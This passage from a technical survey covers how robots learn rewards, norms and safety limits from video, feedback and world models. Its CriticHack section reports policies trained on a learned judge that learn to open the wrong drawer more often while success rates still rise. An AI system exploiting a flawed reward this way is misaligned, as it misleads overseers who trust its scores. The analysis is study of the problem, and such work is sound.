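| Descriptions and real failure videos | About 8% better on simple tasks such as pick-and-place |
| Descriptions, videos and a score for every moment | About 10% better even on pouring and tool use |

People had not scored every moment of these videos, so the researchers asked GVL for ten sets of scores and kept one that ranked the two attempts the same way the evaluator had. An evaluator's single choice between two attempts could thus indirectly provide scores for each moment.

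The result supports the explanation, but only one of the three judges took part, and the failure examples came from the same tasks as the test. This makes it weaker evidence that a collection of failures would help with unfamiliar tasks. One objection is that large models have already learned from plenty of accidents on the internet. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy reply that this footage rarely shows a robot's mistakes together with a person's verdict on them. Another objection is that video omits force, sound and touch. They reply that the evaluators could recognise these failures without those signals, so missing sensors can't be the whole explanation.

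### Opening the wrong drawer

A judge that overrates some failures may still be useful if training mostly increases success. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured what else training increases. In their main test, a simulated arm receives the instruction "open the middle drawer" when the upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The simulator measures these distances, but the judge receives only eight camera frames and the instruction.

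The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it on different rewards, with 5,040 practice attempts per run, and tested every copy on the same 512 starting conditions. The changes are in percentage points:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's estimate of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
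| RoboReward-8B's grade | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, measured by the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. When true completion was the reward, the change in wrong-object failures was too small to distinguish from zero. The runs used the same task, starting policy and training method, so the difference comes from the reward.

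The published recipe gives the robot a reward at every step and ends an attempt once Robometer's estimate of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89% of failures involving the wrong object, compared with 73% of real successes.

A second starting policy, with a different drawer layout, gave a smaller effect in the same direction. Training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training on a reward for true completion raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6. Luo and colleagues also compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in ways other than choosing the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Very few successes became wrong-object failures, and about as many wrong-object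 failures became successes.

The problem also appeared on a physical robot. The researchers built a matching set of drawers and ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm, with 120 trials each for the starting policy and the two rewards. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a wide uncertainty range, from about 4 to 25 points. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion, so an engineer who checked only the success rate would have considered the Robometer policies an improvement.

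### Why the judge looked accurate

An engineer could also have tested Robometer before training, but the usual test would have shown little wrong. It measures how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Robometer got 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts.

This figure mixes two very different comparisons. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress. Successes outscored the other failures 0.914 of the time, but beat wrong-object failures only 0.539 of the time. The overall figure is their weighted average:

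$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Easy failures outnumber wrong-object failures nearly five to one, so the total can hide poor results on the difficult comparison. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the total would still have been about 0.76.

Luo and colleagues identified what Robometer was missing by rescoring stored videos under different instructions. Under "pick up the cup", every score fell almost to zero, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task. But under "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer recognised that a drawer was being opened but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, though by a smaller margin.

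### How training changes the mix of outcomes

A simple model of training explains why both outcomes increase. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces attempt $x$, $p(x)$ the probability after training, and $r(x)$ the judge's score. Suppose that training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

$$\sum_x p(x)\, r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

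The second sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy moves further from its starting point. $\beta$ sets how strongly that change is penalized. Optimization pressure is how hard a planner or training process searches for outcomes that score well, and it is high when $\beta$ is small.

To find the best $p$, define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

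where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)} + \beta \log Z$. With this in place of $r(x)$, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The sum is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$. The best policy is therefore

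$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each attempt's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so it boosts a failure with a high score by the same factor as a success with that score.

Take an invented case that resembles the drawer test. Suppose every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score, and $\beta$ is 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Factor $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × factor | Share after |
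|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 27% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.84 | 36% |

The last column divides each product by their total, 2.31. Success more than doubles, but wrong-object failures also nearly double, even though the judge correctly ranks success first. Under light pressure, an outcome becomes more common whenever its score is above the average for all attempts. The average here is 0.31 because most attempts fail badly, so a wrong-object failure scores well above it.

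Under heavier pressure, the order of the two highest scores decides the result. The next table gives the shares of successes and wrong-object failures if the wrong object scores 0.75, as above, or 0.85, slightly more than a success:

| $\beta$ | Wrong object scores 0.75 | Wrong object scores 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% and 27% | 34% and 31% |
| 0.1 | 67% and 33% | 42% and 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% and 6% | 9% and 91% |

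With a score of 0.75, enough pressure removes most wrong-object failures, but with 0.85, success rises and then collapses. Luo and colleagues observed a collapse in a restricted version of the drawer test, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sources of random noise for the policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

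Choosing between finished attempts also optimizes for the judge's score to some extent. In the first invented case, the attempt the judge scores highest out of four is a success 53% of the time and a wrong-object failure 25% of the time. The policy's own rate of wrong-object failures stays at 14%.

The formula is only approximate for the main experiments, because their training method limited the size of each update instead of using this exact penalty, and because a policy can learn behaviour it never showed before. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the first starting policy's attempts to match the measured rise in Robometer's score, the formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

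### Predicting which object the robot will take

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions before training. They tested this on a second task, in which a simulated arm must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube stands nearby.

The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one. It was therefore more useful to compare the scores of those two outcomes with each other than with the average of all attempts. Robometer was also biased towards the second position. When the wrong cube was nearly the same red as the right one, stacks from that position scored higher, whichever cube the arm used.

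The researchers made a prediction for each of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong-cube stacks | Before and after training on Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Right cube in first position, near-red cube in second | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Right cube in second position, near-red cube in first | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Right cube in first position, other cube near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

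All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on true success removed the wrong-cube stacks entirely. In the other two, Robometer also removed them and raised success to 88% and 84%. Swapping two cubes turned a good training signal into a harmful one, so a judge that works in one kitchen may fail in another with the same objects in different places.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that engineers can run before training:

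1. Run the starting policy, for example a few hundred times.
2. Have a simulator or a person mark successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Score every attempt with the judge.
4. Reject the judge if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the outcomes they would replace.

The check gave the right answer in all nine main studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It also worked on video from the physical robot, where the starting policy's wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all its attempts. Its main limitation is that somebody has to think of a failure before checking for it, so a check for wrong drawers would not detect a judge that scores slamming the correct drawer too highly.

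Changing the policy less during training doesn't solve the problem. Under Robometer, wrong-object failures had already begun to rise at the first checkpoint and kept rising as the policy moved further from its starting point. Stopping early would limit these failures but also give up some of the improvement.

### A misspecified objective

The extra wrong-drawer attempts come from a misspecified objective. The owner wants the middle drawer open, but during practice, in the same scene as the test, the judge gave nearly the same score for opening the upper one. The training signal itself was wrong, and replacing it with true completion almost eliminated the extra attempts, so this isn't goal misgeneralization.

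The judge is also a learned model, and its own mistake looks more like misgeneralization. Robometer's labels correctly give no progress to a video paired with another task's instruction. But the judge can probably fit most of those examples by recognising only the general kind of task, because few of them show the same action on a different object in the same scene. Luo and colleagues recommend training the judge on more examples that do. Training the policy longer with the same judge would only reinforce the error.

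A robot at a dinner table might be told to "clear the empty plates". Taking a half-full plate from a guest who is still eating involves the same reach, grasp and lift as taking an empty one. Early in training, most attempts would miss a plate or drop it. A judge that recognises plate-clearing but not whether the plate is empty would score taking the guest's plate well above those failures. Training on these scores would make the robot better at clearing empty plates, but also at taking plates from guests who are still eating.

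### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no extra labels and no change to Robometer. After each simulated attempt, a program restores the stored scene for each of the eight frames and moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to its original position. It leaves the robot and the named object as they were in that frame, then renders the frames again and sends them to the judge. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back in its starting position and the middle one still closed, so they show little progress to reward.

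On the drawer task, training with these frames raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, and no wrong-cube stacks remained. On the physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training, and the success rate was about the same.

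Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction moved more than a millimetre, made the robot much worse. The starting policy had nudged another drawer by more than that in 85 of its 88 successes, and after training on the rule the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

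The repair assumes training happens in a simulator that can restore each scene exactly. A recording of a real kitchen doesn't allow this, although a policy trained in simulation can later be used in a real kitchen. The repair also assumes someone can list the objects the instruction names. That is easy for "the middle drawer" but harder for "clear the table", which doesn't mention the plates. The judge also still has to recognise success with the right object.

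A further assumption is that movements of unnamed objects shouldn't affect the score. This removes the reward for opening the wrong drawer, but also any penalty for disturbing something else while succeeding. If a robot knocked the coffee cup off the table while collecting a plate, the program would put the cup back in the frames before the judge received them. After training on the re-rendered frames, the share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer, including successful ones, rose by 4.7 points. The rise was about the same with true completion, which also ignores that drawer.

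## How do norms and limits get in?

Norms apply whatever the task, so a robot must not swing a knife past a child whether it is clearing the table or setting it. Instructions, goal photographs and judges of task success mostly leave such rules out, and video is an unreliable source of them.

The last frame of a recording is some evidence of what the person wanted, but no frame marks what the person was allowed to do along the way. How often an act appears doesn't settle the question either:

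| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Common on video** | Stacking plates at the table | Rolling through a stop sign |
| **Rare or absent** | Rinsing a plate in the garden | Eating from a stranger's plate |

A system that treats common acts as permitted and rare acts as forbidden will pick up people's bad habits and refuse harmless things that people rarely do.

### Rolling stops

US traffic rules require a complete stop at a stop sign, but many drivers slow down and roll through when the road looks clear. In October 2020 Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, the test version of its driving software. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the function let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The function had to be on, and the car had to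 be already below that speed, with a clear enough view and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Every road at the junction also had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any of these conditions was not met, the car stopped completely.

Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function, but acknowledged in the filing that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

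Engineers wrote the exception for incomplete stops that led to the 2022 recall, although the recall is sometimes taken as a case of AI copying bad drivers. Designers can therefore replace a rule with common practice without using any training data. A year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included incomplete stops. Those examples alone don't show whether the cause was written code or something a network had learned.

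Learned imitation became a more likely cause with version 12. At a demonstration in 2023, according to InsideEVs, Elon Musk said that the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, and that the system learned from video recorded by Teslas and mimicked human drivers. EVANNEX's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Test Drives FSD v12 in Livestream* quotes Tesla's Elluswamy saying that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had "basically none of that". During the same drive, the car failed to stop fully at a painted stop sign. It may have been imitating drivers who roll through stop signs, or it may have failed to recognise the sign.

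A policy trained by imitation can break rules as often as the people it learned from, or more often. Suppose 80% of drivers roll through an empty junction where they are required to stop. A policy that copies their frequencies will also roll through 80% of the time, and one that always chooses the most common action will do it every time.

Tests of the system may not catch the rule-breaking it learns from human drivers. Sumability's *Tesla's AI Drives Itself With Neural Network*, a short secondary summary, reports that drivers often bend the rules and that the system copies them. It also reports that the guiding measure is miles driven without human intervention. A driver who habitually rolls through stop signs has little reason to intervene when the car does the same.

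Driving logs differ from passive video because a car can record the driver's steering, braking and acceleration along with the pictures. These recordings make imitation much easier, but they contain no more information about what the law requires than the video does. Tesla could switch off a function that its engineers had written, but removing a learned habit means changing the training examples or adding a separate check on the car's actions.

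### Do models recognise norms on video?

A general-purpose AI model could supply such a check if it recognised norms in ordinary scenes. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips from Ego4D, the collection of head-camera video used to train VIP. The questions cover safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination and clear communication.

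Each question offers five possible next actions. The model chooses the most appropriate one, then the best reason for it, and also marks every sensible action. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Staying away would be safer, while helping would be more cooperative, and the preferred answer is to get to dry ground first. AI models wrote the candidate answers, and the researchers removed questions that models could answer without the video. Two people then checked each remaining question.

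People chose both the right action and the right reason 92.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model tested, did so 53.7% of the time, and always choosing the same option would score 25.3%. In a sample of 100 tasks, most of the models' errors came from misjudging which actions were sensible or which norm took priority, and less than a quarter came from misperceiving the scene. When GPT-4o was given five similar examples, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%.

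Rezaei and colleagues describe the benchmark as descriptive, not prescriptive. All the annotators were from the United States, so a perfect score would mean that a model can predict what these annotators find appropriate. Norms differ even between homes, for example in whether an empty plate means that the guest has finished or that the host should offer more.

The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 95.33% for norms in text and 83.58% for norms in images, and leaves video to future work. Tests that require more than choosing from a list still expose large gaps:

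- Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, had 12 systems propose their own actions for 1,420 first-person clips and link each action to visible facts and reasons. The systems often found plausible actions and relevant facts, but struggled to list all the reasonable actions and to connect each one to the right facts.
- *NormGym* (2026) tests whether models learn norms from how others behave and what others punish. They did not do so reliably.

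The reasons that *NoRA* requires matter in practice. A robot might leave a guest's plate alone because the guest is holding a fork, or because the plate looks heavy. If its reason is the weight, it will take a light plate from someone who is still eating.

In *NormGym*, fine-tuning raised how often models satisfied both the task and the norm from 0% to at most 13.7%, even though the test norms came from the same family as the training norms. It also did not make the models much more responsive to other agents' behaviour. This is discouraging because reactions are the best evidence about norms in video. For example, a horn or a sharp look can show that a common act is unwelcome.

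Researchers can also train a model to state the norm in words. *NormAct* (2026) introduces a benchmark of whether embodied agents follow unspoken norms and trains a model, NormPredictor, on synthetic first-person images, each paired with a description of the evidence and the norm. A teacher model with access to the reference norm wrote each description, so what NormPredictor learns depends on who chose those norms.

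### Inferring a rule from what people avoid

Another approach looks for good options that people pass up. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is already known and search for the ban that best explains people's routes. They start from Ziebart and colleagues' model, in which better paths are exponentially more likely, and set the probability of banned paths to zero:

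$$P(\xi \mid C) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} & \text{if path } \xi \text{ obeys the ban } C \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the reward for the path, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the paths the ban allows. A ban makes this sum smaller, so every remaining path becomes more likely. The best ban removes the paths people would most probably have taken, without removing any they did take.

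Say five guests carry plates to the kitchen, and the reward for a route is minus its length. It is −4 across a white rug, −6 round the sofa and −10 through the garden. All five guests go round the sofa:

| Assumed ban | Chance that one guest goes round the sofa | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 0.002% |
| Garden | 11.9% | 0.002% |
| Rug | 98.2% | 91% |
| Rug and garden | 100% | 100% |

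Banning everything nobody did always gives the best fit. Scobee and Sastry avoid banning too much by adding one ban at a time and stopping when the next would improve the fit too little. With the threshold from their experiments, the method would ban the rug but not the garden, since the garden route was never attractive. The method can therefore distinguish a forbidden route from a pointless one if the assumed reward is right.

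The robot can't determine why the guests avoided the rug. Someone may have spilled water on it, or a dog may have been asleep there, out of the camera's view. The guests' routes and all the numbers in the table would be the same, so the robot would learn a permanent rule from a temporary obstacle. It would make a similar mistake if the guests went round the sofa to talk to someone, because the assumed reward counts only distance. As with inferred rewards, more footage of the same evening would not resolve the ambiguity.

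The method can also miss a real rule. If a sixth guest crosses the rug once, a ban on crossing it gives that trip a probability of zero, so the method has to discard the ban. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that every demonstration must obey a rule for the method to learn it, and hope to relax this requirement. A single rolling stop in the training data would keep the method from learning that drivers must stop.

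In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor mapped as one-foot squares. The reward came from earlier walks with no obstacle. The method found the obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three free squares as blocked.

The calculation treats a physical limit, such as an obstacle, in the same way as a norm. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the law and never accelerates above a certain rate because of its engine. A car with a stronger engine could accelerate faster but would still have to obey the speed limit, so it matters which kind of limit the method has found. In a simulated test, the method also missed a ban on a move that nobody had any reason to make. A robot with a different body or task might have a reason to make it.

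*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this maximum-entropy approach among the most widely studied for settings without chance events. The approach needs a list of possible actions and a known reward, but a video of a stranger's kitchen doesn't include either.

### Latent safety filters

People can also mark directly what must not happen. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, combine such labels with a world model to build a latent safety filter:

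1. People label camera images as safe or as failures, such as spilled food.
2. A classifier learns to turn a latent state $z$ into a number $\ell(z)$, which is negative for failures.
3. A second network learns a safety value $V(z)$, which is negative when the robot can no longer avoid a failure, whatever it does.
4. While the robot works, the world model predicts the result of each proposed action. If the predicted state's value is too low, a safety policy chooses a different action.

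The safety value satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\left\{ \ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big) \right\}$$

where $f(z,a)$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The maximum assumes that the robot makes the safest choices from then on, and the minimum records the worst moment along the way.

Suppose the robot is carrying a tray of glasses, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a level tray, 0.5 for a steeply tilted one and −1 once the glasses have fallen. If the glasses are certain to fall once the tray tilts steeply, the tilted state has a value of $\min\{0.5, -1\} = -1$. The level state has a value of 1 because the robot can keep the tray level. The classifier alone would permit the tilt, since no glass has fallen yet, but the filter blocks it.

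The task can't outweigh this limit, because $V$ is the worst value along a movement, however many plates the movement would clear. LeCun's guardrail objectives are instead added to the total cost, so the task can outweigh them. The filter also works with any policy, or with a person steering the arm.

The researchers compared the filter with a penalty in a simulated task, where an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. A policy trained with a penalty for toppling still knocked a block over in 36% of 50 runs. Adding the filter reduced this to 20% and raised safe success from 64% to 80%.

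In a test on a real robot arm, the limit was that it must not spill an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings that included the arm's actions: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. This data is very different from passive video, because the model needs the actions to predict the arm's effects and some spills to predict spilling. Without the filter, a policy that had learned a bad way to lift the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. A good policy spilled one sweet across 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

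### Unfamiliar states

The same filter still prevented spills when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the similarity between the bags, but that the world model had too little data to predict how a stiffer bag would move.

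A world model can also be wrong in ways that hide danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe place, so the safety filter lets the car continue.

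Their version treats unfamiliar predictions as failures too. Several networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement gives an uncertainty $u$. The measure tries to count only disagreement that comes from missing knowledge, not randomness that all the networks expect. The number that marks a failure becomes

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\left\{ \ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u) \right\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. If $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the result is negative even when the predicted scene looks safe. The researchers set $\epsilon$ using familiar recordings, so that the filter rarely flags situations like those in its training data.

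They tested the filters on 1,000 starting positions in a simulated task, where an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without letting the top one fall off:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty-aware | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The uncertainty-aware filter cuts the original's failure rate by a third but intervenes about five times as often. In a Jenga test with a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and the uncertainty-aware filter prevented more collapses than the original. Seo and colleagues note that a familiar prediction can still be wrong and that the complete filter has no formal guarantee.

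Caution can also come from details that the latent state leaves out. A filter has to treat tilting an empty glass and tilting a full one alike if the encoder gives both the same latent state, though only the second is dangerous. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this effect by grouping recorded actions with similar latent states and counting the safe ones that share a group with a dangerous one. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 safe actions in a log are in such mixed groups. To reject every dangerous action, a filter that makes one decision per group must also reject at least 20% of the safe ones.

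One study compared three designs on a visual navigation task, holding each to the same statistical limit on accepting dangerous actions. The first trained a classifier on the world model's existing latent states, the second added safety labels to the world model's own training, and the third trained a separate encoder on safety labels alone. The third design rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. This is evidence from a single task that latent states learned for prediction are not the best basis for limits. People's labels may need to shape the robot's perception as well as its judgments about safety.

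### Who decides what counts as a failure?

For the Skittles test, the researchers themselves labelled visible spills in the recordings. For the block tasks, the labels came from simulator measurements, using a definition the researchers had written. A household robot trained this way would use a definition of failure chosen by someone outside the household.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the limit with a picture of what must not happen. For example, a user may forbid sweeping objects into one part of a table today and want them there tomorrow. The filter measures how similar the predicted state is to the picture. People still have to provide labels before the user takes a picture. Similarity between the world model's raw latent states matched people's idea of failure poorly, so the researchers trained an extra network on labelled data to extract the features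 that matter. They then set the threshold using pairs of states labelled as similar or dissimilar.

Many limits are easier to express in words than in pictures. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes a written constraint, such as an instruction to avoid certain objects. In simulated pick-and-place, wiping and stacking tasks, the filter reduced violations and partly transferred to constraints absent from training. They also tested eleven vision-language models as labellers, which could replace much of the hand labelling. They counted any disturbance of a named object as a failure, including touching, tilting or spilling it. That definition suits an heirloom vase but is too broad for a wine glass that the robot has to move out of the way.

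All these filters suit physical accidents better than social rules. If labellers mark only collisions as failures, the safety value stays high when a car rolls through an empty junction. They could mark the illegal crossing, but a single frame doesn't show whether the car stopped two seconds earlier, so the latent state would have to include that history. Permission is harder still, because whether the robot may take a half-full plate can depend on a nod, or on something the guest said ten minutes ago.

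A filter also can't easily express everything a robot must do. It can stop the robot from dropping a pan on someone, but it won't make the robot warn a guest that the pan is hot unless someone finds a way to label silence as a failure.

### Written rules for robots

Rules in plain language can cover permissions and duties as well as accidents. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, develops ways to generate sets of such rules, called constitutions, for robots. Its benchmark, ASIMOV, tests how well AI models judge everyday dangers.

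People don't have to write all the rules. The paper describes an automatic process that produces difficult cases and amends the constitution. This improved agreement with the benchmark's answers. The amendments tended to make the rules more general. For example, a rule against handing a knife to a child might become a rule against giving anyone an object they can't use safely. The broader rule also covers scissors and boiling water, but the model must determine who can safely use what.

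A rule helps only if the model recognises when it applies. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark with three parts. The first uses real injury scenarios to test whether models understand the risk and severity of injuries. The second tests whether they respect the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. The third uses generated video to test whether they notice danger as it develops.

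The paper found a gap between models' performance on text and on other kinds of input. A model may therefore correctly answer a written question about whether a pan handle should stick out over the edge of a stove, but fail to act on this when the handle appears on camera. Further training that taught models to reason before answering gave the best results on safety constraints.

According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, every major model in the ASIMOV-2.0 tests violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, so current models probably violate fewer. Google DeepMind added a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

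Google DeepMind combines written rules with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers, in which the model reasons about safety before acting and separate low-level systems handle physical protection, such as avoiding collisions. If the model misreads a scene, a collision system can still stop the arm before it hits someone, but it can't prevent mistakes that don't involve a collision, such as taking a guest's unfinished dinner.

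*ARC* also points out that passing ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. A rule about knives and children could apply in every home, but it is up to the people in each home whether the robot may enter a guest's bedroom to collect a glass.

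## How much does direct human labelling and feedback add?

A robot can also learn what the people in a particular home want by asking them to label its behaviour. Once it has a world model, they can label actions it hasn't taken yet.

| What a person labels | A question at the dinner table | What the answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Events in a recording | When did the glass tip over? | The moment when a reward or penalty is due |
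| Two outcomes | Which of these tables would you rather have? | Which one should score higher |
| Similarity between behaviours | Which of these is more like the way you would carry a glass? | Which visible differences matter |
| Predicted futures | Would you mind if the robot did this? | A verdict before anything breaks |

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most people find it easier to choose between two videos than to score each one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, had the same annotators do both for generated clips. Reward models trained on the choices were consistently more accurate than those trained on the scores, partly because annotators could often see a difference between two clips they had scored the same.

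The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn people's choices into a reward. It sets the odds that a person prefers video $A$ to video $B$ at $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$, where $r$ is the learned reward. Rank2Reward applies the same model to timestamps instead of people's choices.

Suppose the robot carries all the plates in one tall stack in video $A$ and makes two trips in video $B$. Forty people watch both, and 30 prefer $B$. The model fits best when $e^{r(B)-r(A)} = 3$, so $B$'s reward should be $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than $A$'s. Rewards of 0 and 1.1 fit these choices as well as 100 and 101.1 do, so comparisons can't show that both options are unacceptable. For example, if both videos show the robot taking a plate from a guest who is still eating, the video where it does so more gently gets the higher reward.

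The basic formula also does not allow for ties. Liu and colleagues found that it often gave clearly different rewards to clips that annotators considered equal. Using a version in which two clips with the same reward tie two thirds of the time brought the rewards of clips that annotators had tied much closer together.

### Three experiments in Minecraft

Researchers have tried several kinds of label in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and build. In OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and kept about 70,000 hours of clean footage. Online video doesn't record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid contractors to play and recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of this play to infer each action from the frames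 before and after it, and it got 90.6% of key presses right. The network then labelled the online video, and the researchers used the labelled video to train a policy to imitate the players.

These labels record what players did but don't rate whether it was worth doing. The policy learned to chop down trees and hunt animals, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables (the workbenches needed for most tools) per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. To make a diamond pickaxe the policy's goal, Baker and colleagues rewarded it for each item needed along the way, with higher rewards for later items. After about 1.3 million practice games, the policy made the pickaxe in 2.5% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. People with the same goal made the pickaxe in 12% of games and found diamonds in 15%. A policy that had the same rewards but no pretraining on video achieved almost nothing.

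The BASALT contests used Minecraft tasks whose success a program cannot check, unlike obtaining a diamond pickaxe. The tasks were to find a cave, build a beautiful waterfall, pen some animals, and build a house in the style of a village. The last two had to be done without harming the village. The organisers supplied no reward function. Instead, people watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one.

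*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team in the first contest, NotYourRL, trained a reward model on comparisons between clips of play. The team was short of time, so a program chose the better clip in each pair. It always preferred human play to the agent's, the agent's to random play, and later clips to earlier ones. The reward model predicted these choices with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of its entry. Telling a person's play from a bot's is probably easy, and a model can do it without learning much about what makes a good waterfall.

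Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, collected 3,049 valid judgements from 65 people for the second contest:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two expert people | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.73 |
| Plain imitation, supplied by the organisers | −0.32 |
| KAIROS and KABasalt, which used people's preferences | −0.36 and −0.38 |
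| Random actions | −1.35 |

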